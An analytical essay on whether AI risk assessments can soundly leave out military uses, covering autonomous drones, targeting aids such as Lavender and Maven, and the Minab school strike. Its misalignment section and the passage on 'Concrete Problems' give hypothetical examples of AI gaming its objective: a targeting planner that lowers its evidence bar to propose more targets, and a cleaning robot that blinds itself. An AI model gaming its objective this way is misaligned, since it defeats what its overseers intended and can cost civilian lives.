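# Whether AI risk assessment should leave out military uses, and what follows for strategy

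## What leaving weaponisation out means

People who assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) study what harm it could do, how that harm could happen, and what governments and companies should do about it. Some of them cover weapons and armed forces. Others study only civilian uses such as medicine, driving or office work, but the policies they recommend on who may download a powerful model or buy the chips to train one often apply to armies as well as hospitals.

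The best-known recent work to set military uses aside is *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. In a passage on arms races, they "explicitly exclude military AI" from their analysis because it involves "classified capabilities" and has "unique dynamics" that need a deeper analysis than the essay can give. A little later, in a parenthesis, they agree that military AI is "an area of concern" but repeat that they do not consider it.

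The exclusion comes at an odd point, just after Narayanan and Kapoor define an arms race as competitors deploying ever more powerful AI with inadequate oversight. They name militaries among those competitors, along with companies and policymakers in different countries. Excluding militaries leaves an argument about firms and civilian regulators.

Their general position, the normal-technology view, is that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and that people and organisations can and should stay in control of it. They think the usual notion of superintelligence is incoherent and expect most of the danger to come from people using AI for their own ends.

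*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. The group expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and to end up far beyond human abilities. It bases most of its case on early adoption by the AI companies, the government and the military. The camp it is replying to leaves out the military, which may explain some of the difference between their forecasts.

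### Military AI and weaponisation

Military AI is any AI that armed forces use or that others run for them. Weaponisation is the use of AI in weapons, or in the planning, targeting, intelligence and cyber operations that direct force. Some military AI is not weaponised, such as software that predicts when a truck will need a new gearbox. Weaponisation can also happen outside the military, as when a terrorist group uses AI to develop a poison.

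Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI, but they discuss bioterrorism and cyberattacks as forms of misuse. They argue that the best defence against AI-assisted bioweapons is to screen and control materials, and that AI tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders. They therefore cover the part of weaponisation where the attacker is not an army.

There is also no agreed definition of "military". Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a study from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, that some states use their armed forces for policing, border control and disaster relief, while others confine them to fighting. A face-recognition system at a border post could therefore count as military AI in one country and as police equipment in another.

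The line between weaponisation and other uses is also blurred inside the armed forces. In *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons*, Grand-Clément (2023) counted 18 military tasks in command and control, information management, logistics and training that come before anyone selects or attacks a target. Some of these tasks indirectly affect who gets killed, because people use the results to choose targets.

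### What weaponisation looks like

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to the International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, Ukrainian commanders and investigators concluded that operators had sent the drone towards the area and that its software had then picked the target, most likely some propane tanks of a kind it had learned to recognise. They based this on the wreckage, which contained small commercial Nvidia computers and no communication antennas. The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio. However, the investigators inferred what the target was, and the account comes from one side in the war.

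In April 2026 The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reported a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that no system on the Ukrainian battlefield could find, select and engage targets on its own. Some drones did have terminal guidance, which is software that flies the last stretch to the target so that the attack no longer depends on a radio link the enemy can jam. The think tank put the hit rate of small attack drones at 10 to 20 per cent without this guidance and 70 to 80 per cent with it. When a human has picked the target, such a drone falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon system, but it is still a case of weaponisation.

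Decision-support systems are software that proposes targets, assessments or plans to a human who formally decides. The usual examples are Lavender and Gospel, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza. Sullivan (2026), a law professor at the US military academy at West Point, writes in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* that such tools took the military from identifying 50 targets a year to 100 a day, about 700 times as many. Sullivan adds that nobody outside knows how accurate the systems are.

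Ukraine has an intelligence and surveillance platform called Griselda that processes intercepted Russian communications and military group chats. The Decoder reports that Griselda's founder told researchers it replaces 99 per cent of the human work of transcription and analysis. That figure comes from the product's maker, but civilian offices use language software every day for the same task of turning speech into searchable text.

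The public record is less specific on the remaining two kinds, cyber operations and chemical and biological weapons. Persi Paoli and colleagues list stronger offensive cyber capabilities among the military uses of AI, and they say the debate on chemical and biological weapons is about early research, such as the discovery of new agents. They name no particular operation or weapon in either case. Paul Scharre, who writes on military technology, expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption of AI in cyber operations. According to the summary of his interview with Luisa Rodriguez, this is because physical logistics slow down other kinds of warfare, while cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed.

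### Why general-purpose models blur the line

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military systems, takes up Scharre's comparison of AI with electricity and the combustion engine. It concludes that people should judge particular systems in particular roles instead of arguing about AI as such. A risk assessment that follows this advice can leave out military roles. This becomes difficult when one product fills civilian and military roles at once, as a general-purpose model can. A general-purpose model is an AI model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, that people can put to many uses its developer did not choose.

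One example is the dispute over the terms of use for Claude, a commercial language model made by the American company Anthropic. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk because the company had put restrictions on military use into its contract. Less than a day later, according to Sullivan, the US military reportedly used Claude as it began operations in Iran. According to CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, the Pentagon believed it needed such models without guardrails to stay ahead of competitors, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned of domestic mass surveillance and of weapons that kill people without a human choosing the target.

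Other developers are in the same position. Sullivan reports that in mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) mentions plans to put commercial models such as xAI's Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's strategy also requires it to adopt frontier models, the most capable on the market, within 30 days of release. If the department meets that deadline, a leading model will be a purely civilian product for a month at most.

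Commercial hardware and data can also be put to military use. The computers in the Zaporizhzhia drone were commercial parts. Clearview AI, a face-recognition company that collected its pictures from the internet, offered its services to Ukraine and claimed to hold two billion images from Russian social media. Wood and colleagues caution that the reliability of its system is unclear.

An analyst can choose to study only how a model is used in offices and schools, but a government's decision to restrict the model, release it, or control the chips used to train it also affects military users. Rules on a single use, such as software for screening job applicants, mostly avoid this problem.

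### Four kinds of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor sort AI risks into accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment, and systemic harms such as inequality. Many of the dangers of military AI can be classed as accidents, misuse, misalignment, or structural risk, a broader category that includes arms races.

An accident is unintended harm caused by a system failure. Persi Paoli and colleagues give the example of a surveillance drone that mistakes a civilian man for a combatant because its software learned from data in which most combatants were men.

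Misuse is harm by a person or organisation that uses AI with harmful intent. A terrorist who asks a model for help with a pathogen is a clear example. Armies fit this definition less easily, because they intend to harm an enemy but the law of war permits some of that harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, such as phishing emails and bioterrorism, don't involve harm that might be lawful.

Misalignment means that an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. It differs from an accident because the system does what its design or orders specify, but these fail to capture what people wanted. Suppose a headquarters scores a planning system by the number of targets it proposes, and the system learns to accept weaker evidence for each. No component has broken, but no officer wanted the result. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint statement published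 by Asterisk in November 2025. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the *AI 2027* team that AI systems will continue to be misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests miss. They also agree that today's systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor have therefore since taken a position on that one military use.

Structural risk is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives between actors, without a malicious user or a faulty system. In a thought experiment from OpenAI, AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, so that a decade brings a century's worth of advances. Nuclear-armed submarines deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them. If the new sensors could find them, the country that owns the submarines would have reason to fear a first strike and to act sooner in a crisis, even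 though every sensor worked as intended and nobody had broken a rule. The tenfold figure is an assumption and the sensors do not exist, but the same pressure would arise if a country only believed that its submarines were becoming easier to find.

A single event can be hard to categorise. If the Zaporizhzhia drone mistook some other object for a fuel tank, the strike was an accident. If it correctly identified the sort of tank it had learned to attack, but its operators had wanted to hit only military fuel stores, the strike was closer to misalignment. If they were content to hit a civilian gas station, it was misuse. The wreckage doesn't show which of these is true, and the people who could tell are in the Russian armed forces, so "classified capabilities" is a fair description of the obstacle.

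### Deferring, dismissing and exempting

A scope exclusion is a statement that an analysis or a law does not cover a subject. Readers can easily mistake it for a judgement about how dangerous the subject is, because three different acts all look like leaving something out.

Leaving weaponisation out can mean deferring it, which is a decision about where to spend effort. Grand-Clément did this in the opposite direction from Narayanan and Kapoor. She left out the selection and attack of targets because diplomats at the United Nations had talked about little else, and she ended by asking that future discussions cover both targeting and the uses she had examined.

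Dismissing a risk means judging that it is small or too doubtful to drive policy, and that judgement needs an argument. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to dismissing catastrophic misalignment. They call it by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that the true risk may turn out to be zero, and they spend several paragraphs explaining why. They offer no comparable argument about military AI, which is the best evidence that they meant to defer the subject rather than dismiss it.

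Legislators grant an exemption when they decide in law that certain rules will not bind certain users, as the European Union did for military systems in its AI Act. They may do so for reasons unrelated to how safe those systems are.

Postponing work on weaponisation can turn into dismissing it without anyone deciding to, if nobody does the work and readers apply the conclusions anyway. Some of that work has now begun. Sullivan starts from the sentence that excludes weaponisation and argues that the pressures that slow civilian adoption are weak or even reversed in armed forces, so rules modelled on civilian life may fail there.

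Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice covers AI in general. They want governments to pursue resilience (limiting the damage from shocks) and reject nonproliferation (limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI). The nonproliferation measures they list are export controls on hardware and software, licences to build or distribute powerful AI, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. All these measures affect which AI armed forces can obtain.

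Whether a conclusion reached without military uses still holds once they are added depends on its premises. One of the arguments against nonproliferation is that the cost of training a leading model is insignificant for a nation state, and this is equally true when the state wants the model for its army. The case for expecting people to stay in control rests partly on the premise that badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. That premise doesn't carry over to a defence ministry, because it doesn't depend on customers.

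## Why analysts leave military uses out, and when that is sound

Every study of AI risk leaves something out. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded a group of users, while most of the best-known earlier studies set their scope by the cause of the harm or the type of AI system, and so covered the armed forces only in part.

### How earlier studies drew their scope

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) covers only accidents in machine learning systems. Its introduction lists privacy, security, fairness, economic effects and military implications as concerns raised by recent progress. The next paragraph expresses strong support for work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but omits military implications from that list.

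Leaving out military uses weakens the paper little, because most of its claims are about how machine learning goes wrong, whoever uses it. The paper's running example is an office cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for an environment free of messes, it may disable its own vision so that it finds none. The imagined military planning system that lowers its standard of evidence to propose more targets has the same fault.

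Amodei and colleagues write that systems which only give recommendations to people, such as speech systems, typically have limited potential to cause harm compared with systems that control machinery. This applies poorly to military systems such as Lavender and Gospel, which also only give recommendations but recommend targets to attack.

A study of accidents can include military uses without much trouble. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, lists weapons platforms alongside cars, power plants and hospitals.

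*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) covers cases where an individual or organisation deliberately uses AI to undermine the security of others. That scope can include armies, and the report discusses attacks with autonomous weapons. It excludes threats that arise between actors who mean no harm. Its two examples are rivals who neglect safety to get ahead of each other, and conflicts that spiral out of control because autonomous weapons act ever faster. The report describes such threats as "real, important, and urgent" and calls for further study.

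A year later, one of the 26, Allan Dafoe, co-wrote *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe 2019), which argued that people who sort risks into accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step before the harm. It compared AI to the European railways before the First World War. Because the timetables interlocked, governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent interpretation this helped to bring about a war that most of them saw as defensive. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, so the example shows what the two categories can miss. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still disagree about how much the railways mattered. Their AI examples include nuclear deterrence, cyber operations and autonomous weapons, so the paper brought military uses back into scope.

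Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, chose their subject by the size of the harm, focusing on existential risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's potential. Weaponisation is first in their list of eight speculative hazards, and they suggest it could be an "on-ramp" to other existential risks. They also list an AI arms race and the incentives to build AI weapons among the risks that concern society as a whole.

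The latest international reviews choose what to cover by type of system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts advised on, covers the most capable general-purpose systems and the risks that emerge at the frontier of their abilities. According to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, the report found increasing concern about deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which over 100 people from 13 countries discussed at a meeting in May 2026, uses the same definition of general-purpose AI. It leaves out policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

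A scope limited to general-purpose AI includes some military uses and excludes others. It covers a commercial language model that a headquarters uses to plan an operation. The terminal guidance on a small drone falls outside it, as the self-driving car does, because it does only one job. In both reviews, the limit to general-purpose systems is enough to produce this split without a separate rule on military uses.

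### How often risk frameworks mention weapons

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected published frameworks that list or classify the risks of AI. The March 2026 version has 74 frameworks and 1,725 risks. They found at least one risk under the heading "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" in about 43 of the 72 frameworks they could classify (60 per cent).

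The heading covers much more than weapons held by armed forces. It includes criminals who use a chatbot to write malware, and a small drug company that used generative AI in 2022 to come up with 40,000 nerve agents in less than six hours. The share of frameworks that discuss military weapons is therefore probably lower than 60 per cent. But Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that were not in English or that dealt with a single sector, so specialised studies of military AI could not enter the count. The figure measures how often general surveys mention the subject and can't show how much work exists on it.

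Slattery and colleagues put autonomous weapons in the category of malicious actors and misuse, because in most cases a person decides to use them. They add that such weapons can fail in ways that neither the developer nor the operator intended.

Races come up much less often. Only 21 per cent of the frameworks mention competitive dynamics, in which companies or states rush unsafe systems into use to gain an advantage. Only 7 per cent mention risks from AI systems interacting with one another, which could include an escalation of military tensions. So the typical survey has the same gap that Brundage and colleagues left in 2018. It covers what a malicious person could do with a weapon, but seldom what two cautious governments might do out of fear of each other's weapons.

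### The reasons for leaving military uses out

No framework in the repository covers all 24 of the repository's headings, and the median covers 8, so leaving out a large subject is normal and analysts don't need a special excuse for it. But some of the reasons people give for leaving out military uses are better than others.

Narayanan and Kapoor's first reason for leaving out military uses is that the evidence is secret. Writers on military AI have to rely on manufacturers, like the founder of Griselda, or on investigators from one side of a war. Mixing figures from these sources with good data on hospitals and offices may make a study less reliable.

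But secrecy makes the military risk uncertain, not small. An analyst who recommends a policy without counting its military effects in practice treats them as zero, and no public evidence supports that number either. Civilian AI has a milder form of the same problem, as Slattery and colleagues point out that companies often consider their data and methods proprietary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so policymakers can go wrong by acting early or by waiting. The report responds by setting out existing knowledge as concretely as possible and pointing out the gaps. An analyst could do the same for armed forces, though the gaps would be larger.

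Analysts also leave military uses out because armed forces have their own body of law and specialists, and governments discuss weapons in separate forums. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, governments have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Since 2023 they have also paid more attention to military AI in general, at the United Nations and at a series of summits on its responsible use. An expert on hospital software would probably add little to these talks.

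When diplomats and civilian analysts divide the work, each group can assume the other has covered the risks that fall between them. Diplomats have concentrated on weapons that pick their own targets, and civilian analysts on companies and their customers. Both can easily overlook a company that sells one model to both an army and a hospital. The work doesn't have to be split this way. Brundage and colleagues began with a workshop in Oxford that brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism, although even they put off analyzing races and escalation.

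Diplomats and legislators have a more practical reason. States may accept rules on AI only if the rules exempt their armed forces, as the European Union's AI Act does, and a narrow agreement that governments sign can do more good than a broad one they refuse. This is a decent argument for an exemption in a legal text, but a poor one for leaving armed forces out of the analysis behind it. Negotiators can't judge whether an exemption is worth accepting unless somebody has worked out which risks it leaves unregulated.

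States have also sometimes agreed to limit their own forces. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted their missile defences. It lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew. No higher authority could enforce the treaty, but each country could see that it was safer if both held back.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet, because it can make governments feel threatened, tempt them to neglect safety and discourage them from cooperating. They were writing about race language, but their concern extends naturally to analysts who describe AI as a weapon.

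A study that exaggerates a rival's weapons could do real damage by leading a country to adopt similar weapons itself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. A false belief that this had happened could have the same effect as a true one.

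Leaving out military uses doesn't solve this, because defence ministries and arms manufacturers will describe military AI whether or not independent analysts do. Sober work can also calm people down. The Center for Strategic and International Studies found that no system in Ukraine was fully autonomous, which is less alarming than most headlines about killer robots. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* with 25 others, so he apparently saw no conflict between warning against race talk and writing about weapons. The argument he made with Cave is a good reason to choose words carefully and check claims about rivals, but it doesn't require analysts to leave the subject out.

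The remaining reason is that military uses may be a small part of the total risk. Someone who expects most of the danger to come from ordinary crime, or from an AI system that escapes human control, can reasonably spend little time on drones. The repository doesn't show whether that expectation is right. Only 5 per cent of its risks fall under the heading that includes weapons, but this measures how often writers list a risk. A single war between nuclear powers would do more harm than a great many phishing emails, and Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe the risks were, or how they affect one another.

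The military share of the risk may also be hard to separate from the rest. Hendrycks and Mazeika speculate that weaponisation could lead to other catastrophes. If they are right, some of the harm that an analyst counts as loss of control would begin with a weapon. They may be wrong, but an analyst who relies on the military share being small still needs a reason to think it is.

### A test of soundness

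Whether the exclusion is sound depends on what the analyst goes on to conclude. Some simple arithmetic helps to show this. Let C be the harm to expect from AI if only civilians used it, and M the harm to expect if only armed forces used it. The real total will probably differ from C + M, because each kind of use affects the other. Call the difference I, for interaction. Then:

total risk = C + M + I

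A fatal crash in 2018 shows how I could arise. One of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person even though it had detected them early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case to show that competition can help cause what looks like a purely technical accident. Uber's competition was commercial, but suppose a company skips some tests to win a military contract and then sells the same model to hospitals. Any extra accidents in the hospitals count toward I, because they would not have happened if only civilians had used AI.

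Cyber operations are another possible source. Many analysts worry that AI will strengthen attackers more than defenders, which would give states more reason to break into each other's networks before a crisis begins. Civilians depend on many of those networks. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders, this part of I is small. It could even be negative if armies paid to find flaws that the makers of civilian software then fixed.

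I can also be large when M is small. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe a risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where hazard is the source of danger, exposure is how far people come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. They use the multiplication sign loosely, to show that the factors interact. With made-up numbers, a civilian risk with a hazard of 2, an exposure of 3 and a vulnerability of 1 comes to 6. If military competition leaves the software with more flaws, raising vulnerability to 1.5, the risk becomes 9. The extra 3 units belong to I, even if the armed forces never harm anyone directly.

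A conclusion about civilian harm, such as "accidents with office software will stay rare", still holds when military uses are left out if I is small, however large M is. A war fought with autonomous weapons would be terrible, but it would not by itself make office software less reliable. A conclusion about overall AI risk holds only if M and I are both small.

Policy advice is usually a ranking of measures. Suppose a government has a model that finds flaws in software. Under policy A it publishes the model for everyone, and under policy B it gives the model only to companies it has vetted. Policy A reduces civilian risk more because more companies can repair their software, but it also lets foreign armies use the model to plan attacks. The numbers are illustrative, and the value of I is the same under both policies.

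| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in civilian risk | 3 | 2 |
| Rise in military risk | 2 | 0 |
| Net cut in total risk | 1 | 2 |

Option A beats B by 3 to 2 if the assessment leaves out military uses, but loses by 2 to 1 if it includes them. The analyst who recommended A assessed civilian uses correctly but gave the government the wrong advice.

Suppose A cuts civilian risk by c more than B does, military risk by m more, and the interaction by i more. A looks better when military uses are left out if c is greater than zero, but it is better overall if c + m + i is greater than zero. In the example, c is 1, m is −2 and i is 0, so the sum is −1 and the ranking reverses.

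M itself doesn't appear in that sum. If armed forces cause 100 units of harm and both policies leave that unchanged, a ranking based on civilians alone is correct. If armed forces cause only 3 units and policy A adds 2 more, the ranking can be wrong. Whether analysts can leave military uses out therefore depends on how much the policies differ in their military effects, not on the military share of total risk.

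Brundage and colleagues, for example, suggested that researchers explore ways of being less open, including risk assessments before publication and licences for central access to some systems. Licensing might reassure a rival state, or convince it that it was falling behind and had to hurry. Either effect would fall under the military risks they had set aside. Leaving those risks out did little harm because they asked only for the idea to be explored. A government would need to assess those risks before adopting licensing on the basis of their report.

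The units in the example also depend on an unstated value judgement. A pacifist and a general won't agree on how much harm a lawful strike on an enemy barracks does. They may not even agree on the sign of m, because the people an army defends may see a policy that strengthens it as reducing risk, while their neighbours see it as increasing risk. Two analysts could therefore accept the same facts about a policy and still disagree about whether leaving out military uses changes the ranking.

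The test makes secrecy less of a problem, because an analyst doesn't need to know M. In the example, A leads by 1 unit on civilian risk, so the analyst only needs to judge whether A's military and interaction effects are worse than B's by more than 1. Public information is sometimes enough for that, as it is for rules on screening job applicants, which hardly affect an army. For two rival policies on who may download a powerful model, the military difference could plausibly be larger than the civilian one, and much of the evidence needed to judge this is classified.

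## How fast armed forces adopt AI compared with civilian institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that AI will take decades to transform the economy, which would give governments time to learn from mistakes and write rules. They based the forecast on civilian institutions such as hospitals, courts and factories. If armed forces adopt AI much faster, governments will have less time to get the rules for lethal uses right.

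### Why AI spreads slowly where errors are costly

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of AI into four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into a product. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use the product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows. Each stage has its own speed, so a laboratory breakthrough may change little elsewhere for years.

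Their historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric dynamos did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners gained much from dynamos only after redesigning their buildings around the production line and changing how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where errors do the most harm. They had earlier compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these tools still rely on decades-old statistical methods, mainly regression on a small set of hand-picked variables. Newer methods are harder to trust here because testers can't anticipate every condition the software will operate in.

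A failed trial can slow adoption further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly repeating a doctor's diagnosis.

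Regulators also slow civilian adoption. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Companies have another reason to be cautious if they bear the consequences of their errors. Of the four self-driving car developers that Narayanan and Kapoor compare, Waymo was the most careful and leads on safety. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

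This last brake works only if whoever makes the error also suffers the harm from it. Narayanan and Kapoor give counterexamples such as garment factories, meatpackers and steamboat companies, which neglected safety as long as the harm fell on workers and customers. Regulation ended this by making the companies pay for the harm. Their own theory therefore predicts fast and careless adoption wherever the harm from an institution's errors falls on others and no regulator steps in. Sullivan argues that armed forces are institutions of this kind.

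### Rivalry and the order to hurry

Waiting a year for better software does a hospital little harm, but it may leave an army fighting an opponent that didn't wait. According to Sullivan, even a small advantage in speed or precision is worth a lot in war, and planners who don't know how good the enemy's AI is prepare for the worst case. Defence ministries can also buy faster than most public bodies, because their rules allow fast-tracked or secret purchases and experimental use in the field when a need is urgent.

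The best evidence for this is the AI Acceleration Strategy, a memo that the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, issued on 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth told his commanders to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment or estimate either risk. If he meant what AI researchers mean by alignment, he knowingly accepted some misalignment in military systems, but he may have used the word more loosely.

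Hegseth backed the order with incentives. A Barrier Removal Board meets every month and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The department measures how quickly its seven flagship projects put AI into use. It reviews the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI, and officials who refuse a request for data from the Pentagon's AI office have seven days to justify the refusal. Sullivan writes that the private sector has nothing comparable, because firms decide for themselves when to adopt a technology. A chief executive could give a similar order within one company, but nobody can give one to a whole industry.

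The memo is good evidence of what the Pentagon's leaders want, but weaker evidence of what their units do. Its list of "blockers" to remove includes security approvals, testing, certification, contracting and hiring, which suggests all of these were still slowing the department in January 2026. Annett and Giordano report that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has said the department historically deployed too little AI. So the Pentagon's own leaders didn't think it was adopting AI quickly.

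Rivalry can also slow adoption, because an enemy exposes tools that don't work. In Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it had a human operator make the final decision to strike, partly to avoid killing civilians.

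These companies have as much reason to hurry as anyone. They have widely adopted terminal guidance, which raises the hit rate several times over, but most don't yet trust software to choose the target. That looks a lot like the civilian pattern, where adoption follows reliability, except that the testing happens in a war and takes months instead of years.

### Who pays for errors

Some of the costs that Sullivan says are passed on are financial. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts to four competing AI companies at once, which he takes as a sign that it can absorb losses no business would accept, because taxpayers cover them.

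The money is weaker evidence than it looks, because the $200 million for each company was a ceiling, according to the announcement by the CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's AI office. The often-quoted $800 million total is therefore the most the Pentagon could spend under these awards, and may be well above what it did spend. But the contracts did lead to tools on the Pentagon's classified networks within 14 months. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that Biddle obtained through a lawsuit. The companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", and these became the basis of the tools.

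The other harm is to civilians who live near the extra targets that AI finds. Sullivan's main example is the jump from 50 targets a year to 100 a day that he credits to Lavender and Gospel in Gaza. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Commanders make that judgement separately for each strike, and no rule limits the total. If the law tolerated one civilian death for each target of a certain kind (an invented figure), an army whose software raised the number of such targets from 50 to 5,000 could lawfully kill 5,000 civilians instead of 50.

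Sullivan gives no dates for his two figures, and they count all the targets the army identified, including any it misidentified or never attacked. Some of the increase may come from changes in the fighting, since an army at war looks for more targets with or without new software. The figures are good evidence that the tools were in heavy use, but they don't measure how well the tools worked.

People also disagree about the accuracy of these systems. In the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Harvard study group describes Lavender and Gospel as systems for "high-precision targeting" that draw on satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage. Sullivan thinks outsiders can't establish how accurate they are. Both could be right if "precision" means hitting the target the software selected, because a bomb can do that and still kill the wrong person.

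Sullivan also cites Test in Ukraine, a programme that lets foreign arms companies try out their products at the front. The head of Brave1, the government-backed body that runs it, has advertised that companies don't have to wait months for testing permits. When a product fails, Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer the consequences.

A foreign manufacturer does leave others to bear this harm, but the Ukrainian army loses its own soldiers. Armies have strong reason to care about errors that get their troops killed or lose them battles, and much less reason to care about errors that kill foreign civilians. Sullivan's argument is therefore strong for software that picks targets among a foreign population, but weak for software that guides an army's supply trucks through a minefield.

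### Failures that stay secret

Failures of civilian AI tend to become public. A judge notices when a chatbot makes up legal citations, and applicants can sue when a hiring tool discriminates. Armed forces classify the equivalent records, and in the United States the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep them out of court. Often nobody can reach the site of a strike to find out who was hit. Sullivan adds that institutions reward officers for stories of success, so even internal reviews may miss errors.

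He also mentions that misidentification caused about half of the civilian harm incidents that military researchers studied for 2007 to 2012. Those errors came before the current tools, so the human baseline was poor. Secrecy could equally hide an improvement or a decline from that baseline.

The largest public test so far is the US military's use of the Maven Smart System in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, then classifies targets, recommends weapons and drafts strike plans. According to Military Times, it also uses Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. In the first 24 hours, the software produced hundreds of coordinates and the United States hit more than 1,000 targets.

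The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war, or roughly 340 a day. Nobody has published an estimate of how many of these the military could have struck without Maven.

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts go through surveillance footage, with Google as a partner, and the data company Palantir later took it over. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that Maven had helped to identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, this was the first time the US military had said so publicly about individual strikes. Maven took nine years to go from its start to use in a major war. That is much faster than the spread of electricity,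 but slow enough to suggest that some of the usual obstacles to adoption still applied.

On the first day of the war, a US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The attack killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that Central Command officers had created the strike's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Central Command refused to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI was involved.

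Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* said that a fixed military site such as the Minab compound would have come from a list the United States had built up over decades, and that AI was mostly useful for finding unknown or moving targets. By their account, the records were wrong and the reviewers failed to catch the error.

Later reports attributed a larger role to AI. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Bloomberg found that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* adds that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Central Command staff had apparently expected Maven to spot stale information.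 Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

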